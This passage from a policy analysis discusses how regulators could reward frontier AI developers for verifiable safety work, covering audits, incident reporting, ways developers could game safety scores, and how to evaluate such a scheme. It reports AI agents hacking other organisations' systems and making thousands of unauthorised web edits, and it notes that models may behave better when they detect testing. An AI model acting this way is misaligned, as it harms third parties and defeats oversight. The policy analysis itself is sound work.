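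The 84 days include any time before OpenAI noticed the breach, so the delay in reporting may have been shorter. A deadline like the 21 days in EPA's Audit Policy can make a company promptly report the problems it finds, but can't make it look for them. The public doesn't always hear as soon as the authorities do. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays inside the Australian government too.

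A developer can report only the incidents it finds, and Anthropic's first search missed one. In July it looked through about 141,000 test records and reported three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside organisation, it found a set that the first search had missed, and these revealed a fourth case, from January. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

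The number of incidents a company reports is as hard to interpret as a factory's injury count. OpenAI's 19 reported incidents could mean that its models misbehave more than other companies' models, or that it looks harder for incidents and reports more of those it finds.

The law required little of this disclosure. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. Most of what the public knows about them therefore comes from the companies, the victims and outside researchers. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* acknowledges that there may have been much worse cases that companies didn't report or never noticed.

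### How a developer could game a safety score

A reward scheme for AI developers would probably have to rely on tests, thresholds and incident reports, because regulators can't wait for catastrophes to happen and then count them. A developer could improve its score on each of these measures without making its models safer.

A developer could choose favourable tests. For example, if a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing a safety test by luck, and the developer runs five independent versions of the test and publishes only the best result, the model has an 83% chance of appearing safe (1 − 0.7⁵). The developer could also train a model on tasks that resemble the test. Cotra points out that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, which are standard tests of whether models behave as intended, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to do well on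 them. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave better than they otherwise would, which makes test results a weaker basis for rewards.

A developer could redefine its thresholds as its models approach them. Google DeepMind's framework once defined one threshold as AI "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" research compared with the 2020–2024 rate. Zhu found that a later version removed the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. An auditor who measured a doubling could have said that the model had reached the old threshold, but the company could dispute that under the new wording.

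A company can change a threshold without gaming the system, since a first attempt to define a new danger will often be poor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and these may be better than the old ones. But when a company changes both its models and its thresholds between two reports, readers can't easily tell whether the same rating still means the same risk.

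Finally, a developer could report late or leave things out. Even an honest mistake that delays a report can earn a developer an undeserved reward. According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's August report disclosed an eleven-month gap in its automated filters that the company had not noticed earlier, and the company raised its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. If a regulator had based a reward on the earlier, lower rating, Anthropic would have received the reward before it disclosed the gap.

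OpenAI's handling of an incident on a German wiki is an example of partial reporting. Its agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to the site, starting in mid-May. OpenAI said it chose not to disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Researchers also found at least 12 other websites that its agents had reached (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). This wasn't strictly gaming, because no reward depended on OpenAI's number of incidents. But if a developer can leave out incidents it considers too similar to earlier ones, it can keep its count low while the same failure recurs.

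## Designing a scheme for AI developers

An agency that rewards frontier AI developers would have a very different job from OSHA's. OSHA is responsible for millions of workplaces, can count their injuries, and can expect a plant it reviewed last year to have much the same machines this year.

A scheme for AI developers would cover only a handful of firms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, gives about the same number for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act. The worst harm these firms could cause is also so rare, and potentially so large, that the agency can't rely on counting cases after they happen.

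Smaller incidents happen often enough to count, but there is no agreed rule for which ones to include. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies must report. Defining dangerous behaviour by an AI model could take longer.

AI systems also change quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, for instance if the company gives a model a new tool or loosens a filter.

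Finally, many of the people at risk don't work for the developer. Factory workers can tell an OSHA reviewer about a broken machine guard, but Hugging Face did not know whose models had hacked it. Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that customers put little pressure on a developer when its mistakes mostly hurt other people.

One advantage of having so few firms is that an agency could give each of five developers a permanent team, whereas OSHA fell behind on reviewing more than 1,800 sites.

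| Finding from earlier schemes | Does it apply to AI developers? |
|---|---|
| Rewarding low incident counts discourages reporting | Yes, and more strongly, because the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident |
| Auditors are lenient to firms that choose and pay them | Yes, and each client would matter more to the auditor |
| Firms report violations when they expect an inspector to find them | Probably, so rewards for reporting need inspections behind them |
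| Exempting safe firms frees inspectors for dangerous ones | No, because there is no large group of other developers to inspect |
| Membership can identify the safer firms | Hardly, if nearly every developer joins |
| A matched comparison can estimate a scheme's effect | No, because there are too few firms to match |

### The mandatory floor

An agency first has to decide what to require of every developer, including those that don't seek a reward. It could require nothing, require only that developers publish their safety plans, or set minimum standards and send examiners to check that developers meet them.

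A purely voluntary scheme does not cover developers that stay out. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the result as a floor that binds only the signatories. This gap matters more for AI than for workplace safety, because a single developer outside the scheme could cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has proposed a detailed floor. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would cover developers that have used at least 10^26 calculations to train a model and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework on five kinds of risk:

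- chemical, biological, nuclear and explosive weapons
- cyberattacks
- the automation of AI research
- large-scale manipulation
- models that escape human control.

Government examiners would check whether each developer follows its framework and whether the framework is good enough. The government could revise its standards, but not in ways that reduced the public's margin of safety. Several developers have weakened their promises since 2023, and under this scheme they could not weaken them below the government's standards.

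Examiners can't yet measure some of these risks. Khan points out that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. A legal threshold won't restrain developers if nobody can measure whether they have crossed it.

The floor should therefore start with duties that examiners can check now. Developers should have to test for the dangerous abilities that existing methods can detect, protect their model weights, report serious incidents by a deadline, and let government examiners in. The agency can add duties as methods improve, as *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends.

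### The acts to reward

The scheme can then reward safety work beyond the required minimum. Low incident counts and good test scores are poor grounds for a reward, because a developer can achieve both without making its models safer. A written safety framework is little better if nobody checks whether staff follow it. Three kinds of action are easier to verify.

The first is giving auditors access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR's staff "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. But Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that these agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

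To avoid such disputes, an agency should list the models, logs and staff that auditors must be able to reach, including models that only the company's staff use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

The second is reporting incidents promptly. The deadline should run from the day any employee has reason to suspect an incident, as it does under EPA's Audit Policy. But a developer that never looks for incidents will have none to report. Auditors could test for this by planting harmless incidents in the company's systems. If they plant 20 and the company finds and reports 15, the agency can estimate that the company catches about 75% of incidents of that kind. The agency can't calculate this rate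 from real incidents, because nobody knows how many there were. The planted incidents would have to be as hard to detect as real ones, or the test would overstate the share the company catches.

The third is publishing negative results, such as a safeguard that failed a test. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) explains why developers avoid this. A firm that documents its system's weaknesses helps regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it, while a rival that says little avoids this disadvantage. A reward could make up for some of it.

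If the agency paid for each negative result, though, developers might publish trivial ones, much as companies used the Audit Policy mainly to report missing paperwork. The agency should reward developers that register their safety tests in advance and then publish every result, so that a developer that ran five versions of a test could no longer show only the best one.

These three acts make a developer's work more visible, but a developer could do all three and still build a dangerous model. The reward should therefore not replace the protections that apply when a model turns out to be dangerous.

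### The reward

Exemption from inspection is a poor reward for AI developers because there are so few of them. A factory that OSHA exempts is a tiny part of American industry, but an agency that exempts one of five frontier developers stops inspecting a fifth of the firms it was set up to watch.

A safe harbour for severe harm would be worse. Weil argues that liability gives a developer reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, and that a safe harbour would reduce this to doing only what earns the protection. A safe harbour would also deny compensation to people who never agreed to the risk.

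OpenAI's proposal for a federal law rejects "blanket safe harbors". Khan replies that this is "a stance rather than a standard", because it leaves open how careful a developer must be and who can sue. The proposal also doesn't settle whether following the rules protects a developer or only counts as evidence of care. A legislature should answer these questions in the law. It could reasonably let courts hear about an audit, as long as they also hear what the auditor found.

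Penalty relief is a suitable reward for incident reporting, but only where the penalties are large. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) notes that California's law on frontier AI caps financial penalties at $1 million. If a developer has a 10% chance of paying that much, a full waiver is worth $100,000, less than even a basic audit costs.

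The agency also has to decide whether to reward reports of serious incidents, which EPA's Audit Policy does not do. It could reduce the fine for a serious incident that a developer reports on time, leave victims' claims untouched, and set a much higher fine for concealment. Under ARI's proposal, no developer is ever penalised for a truthful disclosure alone, which is a useful minimum.

Lighter paperwork is the safest reward. Several governments could accept one audit report in place of separate filings, which would save the developer's staff time without reducing oversight. Khan warns that the industry can more easily influence a common standard, so public officials should write the final version of it.

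Government contracts could be a stronger reward. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits when governments buy frontier AI, especially for health and defence. An agency can stop buying from a developer more easily than it can take back legal protection.

### Entry and the AI Assurance Levels

A scheme should admit any developer that meets the mandatory minimum standards and agrees to be audited. The size of the reward can then depend on how much access the developer gives auditors. This is better than admitting only developers with good safety records, because there are so few firms that a record test would probably admit all of them or exclude the ones that most need watching.

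Brundage and colleagues propose a scale called AI Assurance Levels, in which each level describes how confident readers can be in an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with its safety filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
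| 2: moderate | Months or more | Some of the workings of key models, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years | Every model, and any process, decision or relevant employee | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tests of the computer hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

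The costs are loose estimates. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if serious investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

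A reward based on a company's assurance level rewards openness. A company can reach a high level and still be unsafe, because an auditor with full access could conclude with great confidence that its safeguards are poor. The agency must therefore respond separately to what the auditors find.

The rewards could rise like this:

- Level 1 would be part of the mandatory floor and earn nothing.
- Level 2 would earn public recognition and lighter paperwork.
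- Level 3 would also earn larger reductions in fines for violations that the developer reports itself.
- Level 4 would earn nothing extra until pilot projects show that it works.

This order also makes cheating harder. A bigger reward gives a developer more reason to fake its safety work, so the agency needs a better chance of detecting faked work. Auditors are more likely to detect it when they can see more.

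The price of an audit is unlikely to deter developers. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $5 billion in revenue, and a $1 million audit is 0.02% of that. Developers probably worry more about losing secrets or receiving a bad report, so subsidizing audits would change little.

The audit should cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues describe how an auditor can assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company. For example, a company's main product might be well controlled while its staff use an internal model with far wider permissions. Or a thief might be able to copy the model weights from a poorly protected server, even though the public service is secure.

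Kalkar and colleagues, by contrast, want each finding to apply only to a particular system and use, and they fear that a focus on catastrophes will neglect everyday harm. Their approach suits a hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool. But a scheme meant to prevent catastrophes has to cover the whole developer, because the danger may come from a system the developer never sells.

### The checker

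Under the White House accord, developers choose their own auditors. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the six signatories have each agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, but that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

Choosing an auditor is riskier in a small industry. In the earlier example of an auditor with 15 clients, a one in 15 chance of being caught was enough to deter a lie about one of them. An auditor with only three clients has less other business to lose, so the chance would have to be more than one in three.

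ARI would begin with government examiners. Once enough private verifiers exist, each developer would face two examinations for each kind of risk, one by the government and one by a verifier the developer picks. Later, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, could replace most of the government's examinations. A large difference between the two results would prompt a review, which would help expose lenient verifiers.

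Developers' fees would go through a fund run by the regulator, and ARI would cap the share of a verifier's income that comes from any one developer. The cap can't be very low, because a verifier that splits its work equally among five developers gets 20% of its income from each.

Kalkar and colleagues also favour a common fund, with an administrator who assigns the verifiers. Another body would recheck a random sample of the verifiers' work, along with the most important cases and any that draw credible complaints. A verifier whose conclusions lacked support would have to redo the work at its own expense, and it could lose its licence for serious or repeated failures. Verifiers would not be allowed to sell advice to the companies they assess.

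*Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. An agency that adopts this payment rule should make clear that it can still pay for accuracy, as the researchers in Gujarat did. Such a bonus depends on whether a second measurement agrees with the first, regardless of whether the result pleases the developer.

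Government examiners are the better choice to lead at first. Khan argues that private assessors make sense when the government has too many assessments to do itself, which is hardly the case with five developers. Khan also estimates that a draft federal bill implied about $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre. That would be $20 million per developer, well above the several million dollars a year that Brundage and colleagues expect their highest levels to cost, although the centre would also have other work to fund.

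The main objection is that the government lacks the necessary experts, and would have to recruit many of them from the companies they will examine. Private verifiers have the same problem. Kalkar and colleagues note that today's evaluators often share social circles, and views about AI risk, with developers' staff. Whether the examiners are public or private, the agency will need waiting periods before people can move between examining developers and working for them. It should also assign outside specialists where its own staff lack expertise, such as in biology.

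### How many claims to audit

An auditor can't check everything a developer says. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators publicly verify or falsify them. A developer might claim, for example, that its monitoring covers every internal AI agent. Suppose it makes 20 such claims and two are false.

If the auditor checks n claims at random, the chance that it finds neither false one is

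(20 − n)(19 − n) / (20 × 19)

For four claims, the chance of finding no false claim is (16 × 15) ÷ 380, or 63%, so the auditor has a 37% chance of finding at least one. For ten claims, the chance of finding at least one is 76%.

Whether that is enough depends on the reward and the penalty. The table applies the earlier condition for faking to be unprofitable, with a faking cost of 1 and a penalty in addition to the lost reward.

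| Claims audited | Chance of finding a false claim | Penalty needed for a reward of 10 | Penalty needed for a reward of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37% | 15 | 169 |
| 10 | 76% | 2 | 30 |
| 14 | 92% | 0 | 8 |
| 18 | 99% | 0 | 0 |

So auditing four claims is enough for a small reward with a moderate penalty. If the agency can only take the reward away, it has to audit 14 claims for the small reward and 18 for the large one.

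These figures overstate the chance of catching a developer if it has made only one false claim, or if the auditor checks a false claim without realising it is false. With one false claim, the chance is 20% when the auditor checks four claims and 50% when it checks ten. If the auditor fails to recognise half of the false claims it checks, the chance of catching a developer with two falls from 37% to 19% for four checks, and from 76% to 44% for ten.

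Some claims also matter more than others. The auditor could always check the four claims that would be most dangerous if false, then draw another six at random from the remaining 16. If both false claims were among those 16, the chance of finding at least one would be 63% instead of 76%. That reduction is reasonable because it ensures that the auditor checks how the developer protects its model weights.

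The agency should write the questions itself and collect the answers before it draws the sample. Otherwise a developer could fill its list with statements that are trivially true or too vague to be false.

### What to publish

Auditors need to see trade secrets and details that could help an attacker, so they can't publish everything. But if the developer controls publication, it can remove the evidence that readers need, as Anthropic did with one of METR's reviews.

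Kalkar and colleagues propose several versions of each audit report. The company and the oversight body would receive the full version, and the public would get a statement of what the auditors examined, what they concluded and what they could not assess. Auditors could report "insufficient evidence" as a result, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw negative conclusions if a company refuses access without a good reason.

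The agency should keep the unredacted report and make the final decision on what to remove from the public version. The public version should also state how many findings are missing and why. If a developer leaves the scheme, its reports should stay online. Reports on sites that withdraw from OSHA's programme do not.

### Expiry and removal

OSHA was slow to remove failing sites, partly because an official had to decide to act against each one. The reward for AI developers should instead expire unless the developer renews it.

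The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits if they published details of their models. They would lose that protection if they acted recklessly or failed to update their documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly discovered flaw, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose that an audit's conclusions lapse once their key assumptions no longer hold. They suggest reviewing slow-changing matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing new models and serious incidents as they arise, and monitoring fast-changing systems continuously.

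A reward could therefore last a year, and end sooner if the developer:

- makes a major change, such as deploying a more capable model internally, and doesn't get it audited within 30 days
- misses a deadline for reporting a serious incident
- refuses auditors the access it promised
- makes a claim that it knew was false.

The scheme should treat honest mistakes more gently, or developers will stop correcting them. ARI would protect a developer that finds and fixes errors in its own filings in good faith.

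The rules must also cover delays by the agency. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer could release its model without penalty if the government failed to finish testing it in time. Khan objects that this would weaken the check most when the agency was busiest, and suggests a short extension instead. The same solution would work for rewards. If an audit is late through no fault of the developer, the scheme could extend the reward once, by 60 days.

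The whole scheme should expire too. ARI's proposal would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it, with a GAO review beforehand. Nine years is a very long time in this industry. Three years would be enough to collect some evidence, and the agency would then have to show what the scheme had achieved.

### Finding out whether it worked

A matched comparison cannot work with only five firms. If all five join, there are no firms left to compare them with. If three join, the other two will differ from them in size, products and attitude to regulation, and five firms are too few for statistical adjustment to correct for those differences.

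Choosing the members by lottery wouldn't solve the problem, because there are only ten ways to pick three firms out of five. Even if all three members did better than both non-members, there would be a one in ten chance of seeing that result if the scheme had no effect. The usual standard of evidence requires a chance of at most one in 20, so the experiment could never meet it.

The agency could learn more by staggering the benefit, with one of the five developers becoming eligible each quarter in an order drawn by lot. There are 120 possible orders, so if the reward has no effect, the chance that all five developers make their biggest improvement in the quarter they become eligible is at most one in 120. That result would therefore be strong evidence of an effect. Three or more of the five would match by chance about 9% of the time, so a partial match would be weak evidence.

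Developers could also distort the results by delaying disclosures until they became eligible. The agency could limit this by announcing each start date at short notice and keeping reporting deadlines compulsory throughout.

Randomising audits provides more data, because each developer makes many claims. If five developers make 20 claims each, the agency could pick 50 of the 100 at random, tell the developers that it will definitely audit those, and treat the rest as usual. At the end of the year it would check all 100. Suppose it found five false claims in the second group and none in the first. Luck alone would put all five in the second group about 3% of the time. One year would be just enough to detect an effect if the audits prevented every false claim, and a smaller effect would take several years to detect. This experiment tests the audits and not the reward, but the agency needs to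 know whether audits work if its scheme depends on them.

Finally, the agency should fix its measures before it grants the first reward. They could include:

- the time between the first suspicion of an incident and the report
- the share of planted incidents that each company finds
- the share of audited claims that are true
- the share of real incidents that outsiders notice first.

The agency should collect these measures for at least a year before the scheme starts, as a baseline. If somebody later invents a better measure, the agency should report it alongside the original ones. None of these measures counts catastrophes, so the agency will also have to study whether they predict dangerous near misses.

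### Mandates or rewards

Some groups would offer no rewards. Under ARI's proposal, passing an examination would never give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or even a presumption that it had been careful. If a safety measure is necessary to protect the public, every developer should have to take it, and none should get legal protection in return.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* also argues for compulsory checks before release, by either the government's testing centre or licensed private auditors. Both groups say the US government already blocks models informally, and ARI says the administration does so regularly and on unspecified criteria. If that is right, developers could find a clear law easier to work under than the current situation.

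The case against relying on mandates alone is that a law can only require what lawmakers know how to describe. Rewards can encourage developers to try better methods before lawmakers are ready to require them. ARI's proposal partly allows for this, because the government can raise the standard for everyone once one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard. But that could discourage a developer from demonstrating an expensive safeguard that it might want to drop later. Rewarding the first developer to demonstrate a safeguard would offset some of this reluctance.

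Compulsory rules may also protect large companies from competition. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, reported concerns that mandatory licensing would help established firms. That is a good reason to apply the floor only to the largest developers, as ARI does. Khan adds that the requirements could still impose costs on any start-up that grows large enough to be covered, so the effect on competition depends heavily on where the threshold lies and who pays.

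Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who support voluntary certification, argue that buyers can't tell a careful AI company from one that only claims to be careful, so careful companies can't charge more for their work. They also worry that firms will do no more than the legal minimum. They cite a survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess AI risks as good. A trusted certificate would help such investors, and customers, judge which companies are careful.

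This argument is convincing where the customer bears the risk, as when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool. It is much weaker for a model that might attack a stranger's computers, because the customer loses little if the certificate is wrong. Even Fathom would not rely on voluntary verification for catastrophic risks. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom staff member argues that laws that only require developers to publish their plans leave them "grading their own homework".

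A third option, proposed by Weil, is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that misjudges a developer's risk has to pay the claims, so it has more reason than a hired auditor to be accurate. The insurer can also reward safety without public money. If a precaution cuts expected claims from $5 million a year to $4 million, the insurer can lower the annual premium by up to $1 million. But no insurer could pay for the largest disasters. Weil notes that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and accepts that the most extreme risks still need public oversight.

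A compulsory minimum with modest rewards for exceeding it borrows from both sides. The accord that six companies signed in September allows for such a minimum, stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Congress could start by making the promised audits compulsory and letting someone other than the developer choose the auditor.

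If Congress doesn't act, a state could run its own reward scheme, but it should offer only recognition and lighter paperwork. Penalty relief would give developers little incentive where fines are small. Developers would highly value protection from lawsuits, but without minimum safety requirements, lawsuits may be one of the few ways to make a careless developer pay for the harm it causes.
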